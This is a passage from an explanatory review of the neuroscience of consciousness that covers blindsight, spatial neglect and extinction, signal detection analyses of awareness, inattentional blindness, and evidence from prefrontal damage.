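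Block pointed to a 2015 experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. They showed each eye a different pattern of moving dots, but made the patterns so alike that people could not tell when one replaced the other. They found negligible frontal and parietal activity at the switches. Block takes this to show that a percept can change without help from prefrontal cortex. A supporter of GNWT can answer that a switch nobody can notice may change only which eye's signals the visual cortex is using, and not experience itself. Choosing between these readings requires knowing whether experience can change without the person having any access to the change, which is what Block and his opponents disagree about. Experiments that interfere with prefrontal cortex, and studies of people who have lost parts of it, provide another kind of evidence.

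## Blindsight: responding to things one says one cannot see

Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) can permanently blind a person in part of their visual field. Some people with this damage can still point to a light, or tell which way a pattern is moving, in the region where they say they see nothing. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight. Many researchers regard it as the clearest evidence that people can use visual information without experiencing it. A minority reply that these people do have an experience, but one so faint and strange that they don't call it seeing.

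### What V1 damage removes and what it leaves

V1 in each hemisphere receives signals from both eyes about the opposite half of the view. A stroke that destroys V1 on the left blinds a person to everything on the right, a condition called hemianopia. Such damage removes all forms of visual sensitivity in the affected part of the view, whereas damage further along the visual system may remove only colour or form, according to *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*. In the first hours and days, patients are usually unaware that anything is missing.

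Doctors map the blind region by flashing lights in different places while the patient looks straight ahead and reports each light they see. Blindsight shows up only when somebody asks the patient to guess. In a forced-choice task, for example, a light appears in the blind region during one of two time intervals, and the patient must say which. A person with no information would be right half the time.

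The first detailed case was a monkey called Helen, whose V1 Weiskrantz had removed on both sides. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, his former student Nicholas Humphrey recalls that she seemed completely blind a year after the operation. He sat with her and offered treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light, and seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts, though she could not tell anyone what any of this was like.

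Weiskrantz studied DB, a man who had lost V1 on the right side to surgery, and could ask him what he saw. In experiments published in 1974, DB guessed where a light had flashed in the blind half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that his eye movements corresponded only weakly to the light's position, but his pointing was much more accurate, especially for larger lights. He also did well above chance at telling an X from an O and horizontal lines from vertical ones. He said he saw nothing, though he sometimes felt that the O was "smooth" and the X "jagged".

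These abilities were narrower than they seemed. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), describes later tests in which Weiskrantz used figures made of lines at matching orientations. DB confused squares with all but the longest rectangles, and straight-sided triangles with curved-sided ones. Weiskrantz concluded that DB had been detecting the orientation of lines and could not perceive shapes.

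GY, the most studied patient, lost all but a small part of his left V1 in a road accident when he was eight. The part that survived serves the centre of gaze. As a boy he walked into lamp-posts, but in the laboratory he could tell which way a pattern was moving in the blind half of his visual field with close to 100% accuracy under some conditions. In a 1997 experiment, he had to choose which of two intervals contained a flashed black disk. When he knew where the disk would appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one position and 97% at another. He also said he was aware of the disk on 65% and 62% of those trials, respectively, so he did not always deny awareness.

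A third patient, TN, lost V1 on both sides, so he has no healthy side to rely on. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he had walked down a corridor unaided, steering around obstacles. The walk is impressive but hard to compare with the laboratory tasks, because it has no baseline like the 50% that guessing would score on them.

Not everyone with V1 damage has blindsight. The 12 people with hemianopia in *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* scored between 44% and 55% on every forced-choice task, which is what guessing would produce.

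### How signals get past V1

Most visual signals travel from the eye to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, and from there to V1. Two smaller routes could bypass the damage. One goes to the superior colliculus, at the top of the brainstem, and on to the cortex through the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus. Humphrey had this route in mind when he worked with Helen, because frogs see with their equivalent of the superior colliculus. The other route runs directly from the LGN to hMT+, an area that responds to motion.

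A simpler possibility is that some of V1 survived. Campion, Latto and Smith raised this objection in their 1983 paper *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* They also suggested that light might scatter inside the eye onto parts of the retina that still had a working connection to V1. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* cites blindsight in people whose surgeons had removed or disconnected an entire hemisphere, so surviving V1 cannot explain every case, though it may well explain some.

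Experiments on monkeys support both routes. In monkeys without V1, destroying the superior colliculus impairs the remaining vision, and so does temporarily blocking its connection to the pulvinar, according to *Implicit Selective Attention*. In 2010, Michael Schmid and colleagues showed high-contrast images in the blind region of monkeys that had lost V1. The animals could still detect the images, and brain scans showed responses in several visual areas, including the one that responds to motion. Inactivating the LGN eliminated both the detection and the responses, according to *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*. The results are compatible because the colliculus also sends signals to the LGN.

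The human evidence favours the LGN. Ajina, Pestilli and colleagues (2015), in *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway*, studied 17 people who had lost V1 on one side as adults. Twelve could detect a pattern in their blind half and five could not. The researchers used a form of MRI that tracks water moving along nerve fibres to trace three connections in each person's brain.

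| Connection in the damaged hemisphere | 12 people with blindsight | 5 people without |
|---|---|---|
| LGN to hMT+ | Intact in all 12 | Untraceable in 1, abnormal in 4 |
| Superior colliculus to hMT+ | Traceable in 8 | Traceable in 3 |
| hMT+ to hMT+ in the other hemisphere | Traceable in 6 | Traceable in 1 |

The match between blindsight and the LGN connection is striking, but the people without blindsight also had lesions about two and a half times as large, so other damage may have mattered too. Among all the patients, the condition of the connection did not correlate reliably with performance. The scans were also too coarse to separate fibres that leave the LGN from fibres that leave the pulvinar next to it. Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection*, addressed this last problem by using fMRI to measure how activity in different areas rose and fell together.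 Among 14 patients, those with blindsight had a functional connection between hMT+ and the LGN, but not between hMT+ and the pulvinar.

These adults may not be typical of everyone with blindsight. GY and most of the people who had lost a hemisphere suffered their damage in childhood, when the brain can reorganise more. Ajina and colleagues also suggest that different tasks may depend on different routes, with the colliculus more important for actions such as moving the eyes to a target.

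### The criterion objection

Knowing how the signals arrive does not settle whether the patients experience anything. Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision, though the damage has made it very poor and quite unlike ordinary sight. He thinks patients deny seeing because they are cautious about what they count as seeing.

The argument uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether something is there. Suppose that every time a person watches for a faint light, the visual system produces a response whose strength varies randomly, following a bell curve. The average strength is 0 without the light and 2 with it, where one unit is the standard deviation of each curve. The distance between the averages, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the person's sensitivity. To answer yes or no, the person also needs a criterion, the response strength above which they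 say yes.

In the table, the light is the same, the person's sensitivity is the same, and only the criterion differs.

| | Neutral criterion (at 1) | Cautious criterion (at 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes when there is a light | 84% | 16% |
| Says yes when there is no light | 16% | 0.1% |
| Correct in the yes-no task, with a light on half the trials | 84% | 58% |
| Correct when choosing between two intervals | 92% | 92% |
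| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2 | 2 |

With the cautious criterion, the person misses 84% of the lights, so a doctor would probably mark that part of the visual field as blind. But the same person picks the correct interval 92% of the time, because that task only requires choosing the interval that produced the stronger response. This choice is usually right even when both responses fall below the criterion.

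Researchers can separate sensitivity from caution by looking at false alarms as well as correct detections. Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of the bell curve. The neutral criterion gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and the cautious one gives −1 − (−3) = 2. The criterion's value, *c*, is its distance from the midpoint between the two averages, which is 0 in the neutral case and 2 in the cautious one. In *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's criterion at about 2 in the yes-no task and about 0 in the forced-choice task.

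So GY was very cautious, but Phillips adds that GY became less cautious when experimenters changed the wording of their instructions. In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright light around the blind half of his visual field and told him to press a key when he saw something, which he hardly ever did. When they told him instead to press it if he was "aware of something", he responded over large parts of the same region.

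Changing the possible answers can have a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested a patient, GR, who showed the usual signs of blindsight when she had to answer yes or no. When she used a four-point scale from no experience to a clear one, her better-than-chance performance was associated with reports of at least a vague experience. Another patient, SL, gave similar results in 2016. When given the option, she reported weak experiences on some trials that she would otherwise have called guesses, and she did no better than chance when she reported no experience.

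Phillips also explains the caution by suggesting that much of what makes sight recognisable is missing. GY could tell red from blue on 92% of trials, but when he closed his eyes and opened them only after the colour had appeared, his score fell to 48%. He seems to have noticed the onset of one colour more than the other, without seeing either as a colour. Someone who senses only that something has happened might reasonably deny seeing anything.

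### Replies to the objection

If patients were only cautious, their sensitivity should be the same in both tasks once the effect of the criterion is removed. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997). Choosing between two intervals is easier than judging one, so they corrected for that difference. GY's sensitivity was still significantly higher in the forced-choice task, whereas people with normal sight showed no such gap when looking at very faint targets. The next year Azzopardi and Cowey found the gap again for stationary targets but not for moving ones. A fixed cautious criterion could therefore explain GY's responses to moving targets, but not to stationary ones.

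A criterion that varies between trials might explain why measured sensitivity is lower in the yes-no task than in forced choice. In the example above, suppose the criterion shifts at random from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 1. The shifts make the responses more variable, which lowers the sensitivity measured in the yes-no task from 2 to about 1.4 (2 divided by the square root of 2). Forced choices need no criterion, so the shifts don't affect the sensitivity measured from them. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves in 2001, and Phillips adopts it.

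Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), argue that GY's criterion wavered for stationary targets but held steady for moving ones because he sometimes experienced the motion and could use that experience to keep his answers consistent. He had no such experience of stationary targets to guide him. They distinguish the response criterion, which a person can shift to suit the task, from a perceptual criterion, a level that activity in the visual system must reach before it produces any experience. If brain damage leaves activity below the perceptual criterion, patients will say no because they see nothing, and their caution will result from blindness. In support, they cite visual illusions that change what people see and appear in the calculation as a change of criterion.

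Michel and Lau's main example is a 2011 experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who made the images in the good half of GY's visual field fainter until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good half and 3% in the blind half. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind half, which counts against a general reluctance to commit himself, but his bets there were less closely related to whether he was right. Phillips replies that equal scores do not imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light as accurately as anyone by the position of the lamp, despite seeing the colours differently. GY might therefore have had different experiences on the two sides and been stricter about reporting awareness on one of them.

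The monkey experiments do not depend on verbal habits. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig (1995) trained monkeys that had lost V1 on one side to touch the place where a light had appeared, and the animals did this well in the blind half of the visual field. In a second task, some trials had no light, and the monkeys earned a reward on those by touching a large outlined square. When a light appeared in the blind half, they almost always touched the square, as if nothing had been there. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, object that the square was missing from the first task, that the two tasks took place months apart, and that Cowey and Stoerig had not measured the animals' bias.

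Yoshida and Isa corrected these weaknesses with two monkeys, T and A. The monkeys answered by looking towards the light, or by keeping their eyes still if there was no light. If a monkey finds the light on 80% of trials and guesses between two positions on the rest, it will score 90% in the forced-choice task. The forced-choice score therefore predicts how often the monkey should find the light when it can also answer "no light".

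| Monkey | Position of the light | Forced choice, correct | Yes-no, predicted | Yes-no, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Blind half | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A | Blind half | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T | Good half, very faint | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A | Good half, very faint | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The drop occurred only in the blind half, and it remained when Yoshida and Isa calculated sensitivity separately from bias. The monkeys were also biased towards "yes" in the blind half, the opposite of GY's bias, although only monkey T's was statistically reliable. Caution therefore cannot explain their misses, but a threshold for answering "yes" that varied between trials still could. The monkeys were also responding to earn juice, which is different from describing their experience.

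So caution alone does not explain blindsight with stationary targets. The remaining dispute is whether activity that falls short of a criterion can be conscious, and measuring sensitivity cannot settle it. Michel and Lau object that if every change of criterion counts as a change in how people answer, no result could show that awareness differs when sensitivity is equal. Phillips agrees in *Better methods won't achieve consensus* that progress requires a theory of how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness.

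### Patients who report motion

Some patients report some awareness of things in their blind field. In 1917, the neurologist George Riddoch described people who noticed movement in otherwise blind regions. GY has compared his experience of a moving target to "a black shadow moving on a black background", and to a mouse under a blanket. Weiskrantz came to distinguish type I blindsight, with no awareness, from type II, in which a person has a feeling that something happened but no real visual experience (*Visualizing the blind brain* defines both). The same patient can show type I on some trials and type II on others.

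In 1998 Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche had GY judge the direction of motion in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks he either reported no awareness and scored at chance, or reported some awareness and scored above chance. In a small cluster of blocks he scored well but reported no awareness. Phillips suggests that in those blocks he had become stricter about what he counted as awareness, perhaps out of boredom.

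Awareness and performance are also correlated in newer work. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* reports on a six-month programme of visual training for people with V1 damage. Even before training, those who performed better reported more awareness. Training increased the share of trials on which people were aware of the images, though that share stayed below half. The classical definition of blindsight may not fit most participants.

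This kind of correlation does not show that people answer correctly because of what they experience. SL scored at chance in four of the five tasks in the 2016 study, yet reported awareness on more than half the trials. Michel and Lau think patients can often sense that something has appeared, perhaps by noticing their own eye movements, without experiencing the feature they are judging. That would explain how a patient could know there was a flash, but not why GY reported seeing movement.

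### Is V1 part of the correlate?

In line with recurrent processing theory, Victor Lamme treats blindsight as evidence that visual experience depends on feedback to V1. Without V1, hMT+ can still respond to motion but can no longer exchange signals with V1. However, hMT+ has also lost its main source of input, so destroying V1 would blind people even if V1 did nothing for experience beyond passing on signals.

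GY's reports suggest that some visual experience is possible without the part of V1 that normally serves it. But he still has V1 on the right, and his brain has had decades to adapt. A child who lost V1 on both sides is a stronger case on the first point. According to *Visual activation of extra-striate cortex in the absence of V1 activation*, the child seemed blind at two and a half, but by seven had better basic vision and no longer appeared visually impaired. The damage seemed to be limited to V1. Magnetic pulses to the brain have also made some adults with V1 damage see flashes of light.

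Mice may depend on V1 even less. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, removing V1 alone had only a minor effect on their vision. They behaved like blindsight patients when they had also lost either the part of the LGN that connects to V1 or the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory. Inferring experience from a mouse's behaviour is even less certain than inferring it from a monkey's.

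V1 could be part of the correlate of some visual experiences even if it is not necessary for all of them. Chalmers's exclusion of damaged brains also applies here, since a brain that has lacked V1 since childhood may produce experience in an unusual way. But during binocular rivalry, most recorded V1 cells kept responding to a picture the monkey did not see, which gives little reason to think that V1 determines what a person experiences. V1 is probably an enabling condition for ordinary sight, because it is the main source of signals to the areas that matter more directly. It may also be part of the correlate of fine visual detail, which adults who lose V1 do not get back.

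The dispute over the criterion affects how much blindsight can reveal. If Phillips is right, experience declines along with the ability to see, and these patients offer no special clue to what makes vision conscious. If Michel and Lau are right, the damage reduces experience more than ability, and researchers can look for what else has changed in the brain. Persaud and colleagues found weaker activity in GY's left prefrontal cortex for images in the blind half of his visual field than for images in the sighted half, even when his performance in the two halves was matched. Phillips points out that this could reflect a lack of experience, or only that GY had less to judge and report.

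## Spatial neglect and the difference between attention and awareness

People with spatial neglect stop noticing things on one side of space, usually the left, after damage to the opposite side of the brain. Their V1 is often undamaged, whereas people with blindsight have lost part or all of it. Most researchers explain neglect as a failure of attention, which selects some of the information reaching the senses for further processing. What neglect can reveal about consciousness therefore depends on whether attention and awareness are the same process.

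### What people with neglect miss

People with neglect may eat only from the right side of the plate and walk into obstacles on their left. Rees (2014), in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, reports that neglect can follow damage to many parts of the brain but is most common and lasts longest after damage to the lower right parietal lobe. According to *Testing for Spatial Neglect with Line Bisection and Target Cancellation*, researchers disagree about the exact site. Some favour the angular gyrus, at the back of the lower parietal lobe, and others the superior temporal gyrus, along the top of the temporal lobe.

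The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. In line bisection, patients try to mark the middle of a line, and those with neglect put the mark too far to the right. In target cancellation, patients try to cross out every target on a page, and those with neglect miss the ones on the left. Patients who do badly at bisection tend to have damage further back in the brain than those who do badly at cancellation. Crespi and colleagues (2026) note that some patients fail one test and pass the other, which suggests that neglect is more than one disorder.

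A variation on the cancellation test shows that neglect is not blindness. A patient asked to cross out lines stops after those on the right. If she is asked to erase them instead, she starts on the right, then finds the next lines, and eventually erases them all, according to *Unconscious mental imagery*. She could see the lines on the left once nothing on the right competed with them. *Disengagement of attention with spatial neglect* (Ptak and Bourgeois, 2024) reviews evidence that people with neglect have trouble withdrawing their attention from one thing to move it to another.

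Competition matters even more in a related condition called extinction. The patient can see a doctor's finger move on either the left or the right, but when fingers move on both sides at once, the patient sees only the one on the right. *Visuospatial Neglect* reports extinction in 24% of people with damage to the right hemisphere. Researchers disagree about whether it is a mild form of neglect or a separate disorder, as *The role of prestimulus activity in visual extinction* explains. Extinction suits the contrastive method because a patient may notice a picture on one trial and miss the same picture on the next.

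### The imagined square and the burning house

Neglect can also affect what people imagine. Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978), in *Unilateral neglect of representational space*, asked two patients from Milan to describe the Piazza del Duomo, the square in front of the city's cathedral, from memory. The patients first imagined facing the cathedral from across the square, then standing on its steps and looking back. Each time, they mentioned mainly what would have been on their right, so their second description included buildings they had left out of the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them showed the same bias when describing the studio where he had spent most of his life.

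The patients evidently remembered both sides of the square, and a loss of signals from the eyes cannot explain why they described only one at a time. The actual explanation is less clear. *In search of the disappeared half of it*, a review of 35 years of research, lists cases that followed damage to the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes, and concludes that the nature of the disorder is still uncertain. Some patients neglect one side of what they imagine but not of what is in front of them.

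In 1988 John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a woman with left neglect two drawings of a house, identical except for flames coming out of the left side of one. She said the drawings were the same. When asked which house she would rather live in, she consistently chose the one that was not on fire. Many researchers concluded that she had understood what the flames meant without being aware of them. Manning and Kartsounis gave the test to a man with neglect and suggested that the reasons patients invent for their choices reflect how much they have unknowingly registered on the left.

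The effect has been hard to reproduce. Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025), in *Burning houses revisited*, tested 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. They used pairs of pictures that differed on one side, some by fire and others by plain shading. In the planned analysis, one patient reliably preferred the intact pictures while calling the pairs identical, and that patient did not have neglect. Looser criteria added five patients, only one of whom showed signs of neglect. All six avoided the shaded pictures about as much as the burning ones, so they were probably not responding to the meaning of fire.

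Other behavioural evidence is mixed. Four patients with neglect were faster at comparing numbers when the answer was the same as for a number flashed beforehand on their neglected side, which suggests that they had processed the flashed number's meaning. But in *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect*, patients took as long to respond when they missed a target as when there was no target, so their response times gave no sign that they had processed the missed targets.

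### What visual cortex does with a picture that goes unnoticed

*Unconscious activation of visual cortex in the damaged right hemisphere* (Rees, Wojciulik and colleagues, 2000) describes brain scans of GK, a man with a small area of damage in the lower right parietal lobe and severe extinction. A face or a house appeared on the left, on the right or on both sides, and he pressed a button to indicate where he had seen something. When pictures appeared on both sides, he usually reported only the right one.

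The researchers compared those trials with trials that had only a picture on the right. GK reported the same thing in both, so the difference in brain activity came from the picture he had missed. That picture activated V1 and neighbouring visual areas in the damaged hemisphere, at much the same places and times as a single picture on the left, which he could see. Missed faces also produced a stronger response than missed houses in the right fusiform gyrus, but only at a lenient statistical threshold. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Evoked Potential Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Vision* (Driver, Vuilleumier and colleagues, 2001) describes a second study of GK, with more rapid trials, in which the difference between faces and houses was clearer.

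*Neural fate of seen and unseen faces in visuospatial neglect* (Vuilleumier, Sagiv and colleagues, 2001) examined what changes when a patient does notice the picture. It studied CW, a 67-year-old man who only sometimes showed extinction and who had had a stroke in the right hemisphere two years earlier. In the scanner, he pressed one button if he saw a face and another if he did not. He noticed 85 of 100 faces that appeared alone on the left, but only 57 of 200 when a meaningless shape appeared on the right at the same time.

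The first comparison found no difference, at the usual statistical threshold, between trials on which he missed the face and trials with only the shape on the right. A more lenient threshold revealed activity in right V1 and in the lower temporal lobe on both sides, just beside the fusiform areas that responded to faces he saw.

The second comparison was between trials with the same display that differed only in whether CW noticed the face. Faces he noticed produced more activity than faces he missed in right V1, in the fusiform gyri of both hemispheres and in the left parietal lobe, which the stroke had spared. When he noticed a face, activity in V1 was also more closely linked to activity in left frontal cortex, and activity in the left fusiform gyrus was more closely linked to activity in both frontal and parietal areas. By the second study, GK had recovered enough to miss only 28% of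 left pictures when two were shown. He showed a similar pattern, with more activity in his right visual cortex and his left parietal and frontal cortex when he noticed the left picture.

EEG recordings do not show clearly how early the difference begins. In CW, a face-specific wave about 170 milliseconds after a face appeared was similar whether or not he noticed the face. A wave at about 190 milliseconds appeared only for faces he noticed, though differences in eye position may have contributed to it. In GK, the early visual responses P1 and N1 seemed to be absent over the damaged hemisphere whenever he missed the picture, so processing was already disrupted in the first stages of vision.

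Driver and colleagues conclude that activity in visual areas, including those specialised for faces, is apparently not enough for awareness when parietal cortex is damaged. That counts against Milner and Goodale's view that activity in the pathway to the temporal lobe may be enough for conscious vision. Emotional processing does not seem to be enough either. Rees describes a study in which fearful faces changed the response of GK's left amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe involved in emotion, just as much when he missed them as when he saw them.

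But *Have I Been Touched?* notes that the activity was usually weaker than for stimuli that patients saw. The same areas might be sufficient for experience when they respond strongly enough, or when feedback sustains the response. The parietal lobe would then enable experience by strengthening activity elsewhere. The extra frontal and parietal activity does not rule this out, since it could come from noticing the face and deciding which button to press.

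### Whether attention and awareness are one process

Losing attention may take awareness away, but Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in 2007 that the two are distinct. They were writing about top-down attention, which people direct according to their goals, rather than the kind that a sudden noise captures. In their view, attention selects a small part of the incoming information, while consciousness summarises what matters about a person's situation so that the person can plan and decide. They also argued that each can occur without the other.

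Koch and Tsuchiya cited studies of masked stimuli as evidence of attention without consciousness. People never see these stimuli, which influence later responses only if people are paying attention at the right moment. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* cites later work by Norman and colleagues in which people attended to objects they were not aware of. Koch and Tsuchiya's evidence of consciousness with little or no attention came from experiments in which people doing a demanding task at the centre of a screen could still tell whether a scene flashed to one side contained an animal.

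The first kind of evidence shows that attention can occur without awareness, so the two are not identical. It doesn't show whether awareness can occur without attention, and several theories imply that it cannot. The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposes that people are conscious of what they perceive when they attend to it, and supporters of GNWT hold that attention helps select what the brain broadcasts. In 2011 Michael Cohen and colleagues found that people often failed to notice natural scenes when their main task was demanding enough, so the tasks that Koch and Tsuchiya relied on may have left some attention to spare. But critics can say this about almost any task, because no experiment has shown that a person had no attention left.

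Separating attention from awareness in the brain requires changing one while holding the other constant. Most comparisons of seen and unseen pictures do not do this, because people tend to attend to what they see. Watanabe, Cheng and colleagues (2011), in *Attention but not awareness modulates the BOLD signal in the human V1*, used a two-by-two design. The target was either visible or invisible, and in each case volunteers directed their attention either towards it or away from it. The experimenters hid the target with binocular suppression, in which a strong image in one eye keeps people from seeing what is in the other.

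Attention had a large effect on the fMRI signal in V1, but visibility had no significant effect. If that is right, the fluctuations that Polonsky and colleagues found in V1 during binocular rivalry might reflect attention to whichever picture people were seeing rather than the experience of seeing it.

The Max Planck Society's *Attention and awareness uncoupled* presented the study as evidence that only attention affects V1. A non-significant result cannot support a claim that strong, and Watanabe told RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, that he did not think the dispute over V1 was fully settled. In 2013 Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and David Heeger found that suppression of this kind did weaken responses in early visual cortex. But it did so even when the target remained visible, so the weaker response did not simply reflect people's failure to see it.

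Recordings from single neurons in V1 do not always show the same effects of attention and awareness as fMRI. Boynton (2011), in *Spikes, BOLD, Attention, and Awareness*, suggests several reasons. fMRI may detect effects too weak to find in individual cells because blood flow combines changes across many neurons. The results may also differ only because researchers have used different tasks with the two methods.

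### Inattentional blindness

The best-known evidence that awareness requires attention is inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one thing fail to notice another in plain view. Unlike people in attentional blink experiments, they are not looking for what they miss. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted the passes in a film of a basketball game while someone in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the players. Viewers missed the intruder 46% of the time, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*.

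People may see the gorilla but forget it before anyone asks. Rees, Driver and others tested this idea with streams of letters printed over line drawings. When volunteers attended to the letters, their brains responded differently to words and to meaningless strings. When they attended to the drawings, fMRI showed no such difference, even though they were looking directly at the words. Rees takes this to mean that they failed to see the words, rather than seeing and forgetting them. But the experimenters assessed awareness only through a later memory test, and fMRI can miss small responses. In *Neural markers of speech processing during inattentional deafness*, a 2025 EEG study, spoken words that listeners failed to detect produced a different response from made-up words, provided the spoken words were relevant to the listener's goals.

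Experimenters usually measure inattentional blindness by asking whether people noticed anything unusual. Someone with a vague impression might say no, out of caution or for fear of seeming distracted from the task. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this possibility in five preregistered experiments with more than 25,000 people. Phillips, who makes a similar argument about blindsight, was one of the researchers.

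In the first experiment, a cross appeared for a fifth of a second and people judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% of people said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then asked people which side the line had been on. Of those who said they had noticed nothing, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

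In three of the experiments, some people were shown no extra object but answered the same questions. Nartker and colleagues used their false alarms to separate sensitivity from caution, as other researchers had done with GY. Each person could be surprised only once, so they analyzed everyone's answers as if they came from a single observer.

| Unexpected object | Said they noticed nothing | Sensitivity of those people (*d′*) | Criterion of the whole group (*c*, neutral = 0) |
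|---|---|---|---|
| Red line, 0.2 seconds | 28.6% | Side 0.51 | Not measured |
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 (not reliable) | 0.85 |
| Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29% | Colour 0.12, shape 0.23, side 0.03 (not reliable) | 0.45 |

The 0.82 is probably too high. People were counting how often black or white squares bounced off the edges of the display, and those who missed the shape may have guessed that it was the colour they were ignoring. The last experiment avoided this problem by using colours that appeared nowhere else. In the remaining experiment, people also rated their confidence. Even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance at saying which side the line had been on (*d′* = 0.34, or about 60% correct).

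These results are for groups, so a score of 63.6% could mean that everyone had a little information, or that about 27% of people knew the side and the rest guessed. Nartker and colleagues favour the idea that awareness comes in degrees, since people who were less sure they had noticed nothing also located the line more accurately. But better-than-chance answers do not establish awareness, for the same reason they do not in blindsight.

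The findings still weaken the argument that inattentional blindness shows awareness requires attention, because that argument assumes people were completely unaware of what they failed to report. But the findings do not show that awareness can occur without attention, since anyone who was faintly aware of the red line may also have given it a little attention.

They also affect brain studies that treat people who noticed nothing as an unaware comparison group. In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, half the volunteers did not report the squares at first. If some of them had seen the squares dimly, comparing them with people who noticed the squares would underestimate the activity that goes with seeing. The P3b result is safer because it depends on people who noticed the squares and still showed almost no P3b wave.

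A similar doubt applies to extinction. Vuilleumier and colleagues had told CW not to guess. During the EEG sessions he reported 60% of left faces when a shape appeared on the right, and he reported a face on only one of 120 trials with shapes on both sides, which implies a criterion of about 1.1, more cautious than in any of the inattentional blindness experiments. Caution cannot fully explain the misses, since he reported 96% of the left faces that appeared alone, presumably by the same standard. But he may have had a faint impression of some of the faces he "missed". If so, the activity they produced is weaker evidence that visual cortex can respond to a face without any experience of it. He had only two buttons, one for a face and one for no face, so his answers cannot show whether he had such impressions.

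## Damage to and stimulation of the prefrontal cortex

People who have lost large parts of the prefrontal cortex usually still see, hear and talk about what they see and hear. Electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex rarely changes what a person perceives, whereas stimulation further back often does. Both findings are evidence against the idea that experience needs the front of the brain, but they do not refute it, because even the largest removals seem to have left some prefrontal tissue, and careful tests show that frontal damage can make brief stimuli harder to see.

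GNWT and many higher-order theories imply that prefrontal cortex is necessary for any experience. A weaker claim is that it influences some of what people experience, for instance by helping to select which of two pictures they see. It may also help people judge their experience, including how clearly they saw something. Both roles are compatible with experience arising entirely at the back of the brain. In their 2025 review, Stockart and colleagues found no consensus on whether the correlates of consciousness include prefrontal regions.

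### People who lost most of their frontal lobes

The neurologist Richard Brickner described Patient A, a man who had lost most of both frontal lobes to surgery. Patient A once toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists. For more than an hour, nobody noticed anything unusual about him.

In a review comparing the front and back of the cortex, Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) use this case and several others to argue that consciousness does not need prefrontal cortex. Koch and Tononi, who both favour the posterior hot zone, co-wrote the review. Surgeons treating a patient called KM for epilepsy removed nearly all his prefrontal cortex on both sides, and his IQ went up. Another patient, a young man, fell on an iron spike that passed through both frontal lobes. He later married, raised two children, had a career and never complained of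 problems with perception.

Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, especially the anterior cingulate cortex, can cause akinetic mutism. People with this condition follow an examiner with their eyes but do not respond to commands. They can look unaware, but those who recover typically say they were conscious and lacked the motivation to respond.

Damage further back in the brain often removes one kind of conscious content and spares the rest. People may lose the ability to recognise faces after damage to the right fusiform gyrus, or to distinguish colours after damage to the lower occipital lobe. Boly and colleagues found little evidence of such losses after frontal damage. For example, damage to Broca's area, in the lower frontal lobe, impairs speaking, but people typically still hear speech consciously.

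They also cite a 1998 study of people in a vegetative state after head injuries. Of those who were still vegetative a year later, 98% had damage to the rear of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Damage to the frontal lobes, which about half of the patients had at first, did not predict who would recover. This is weaker evidence than it seems that consciousness depends on the back of the brain, because people with epilepsy have remained conscious after surgeons cut their corpus callosum. The damage may mainly have been a sign that the injury had torn connections throughout the brain.

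### How much prefrontal cortex the patients had left

Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau defended prefrontal theories in a companion article, *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?* (2017). Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, builds on their point that the brain has spare capacity. Researchers often test patients long after the damage, when surviving tissue may have taken over the lost functions. The evidence also has a survivorship bias. An injury that destroyed the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides would probably kill most people or leave them unable to do any task, so the literature covers only patients who were well enough to study.

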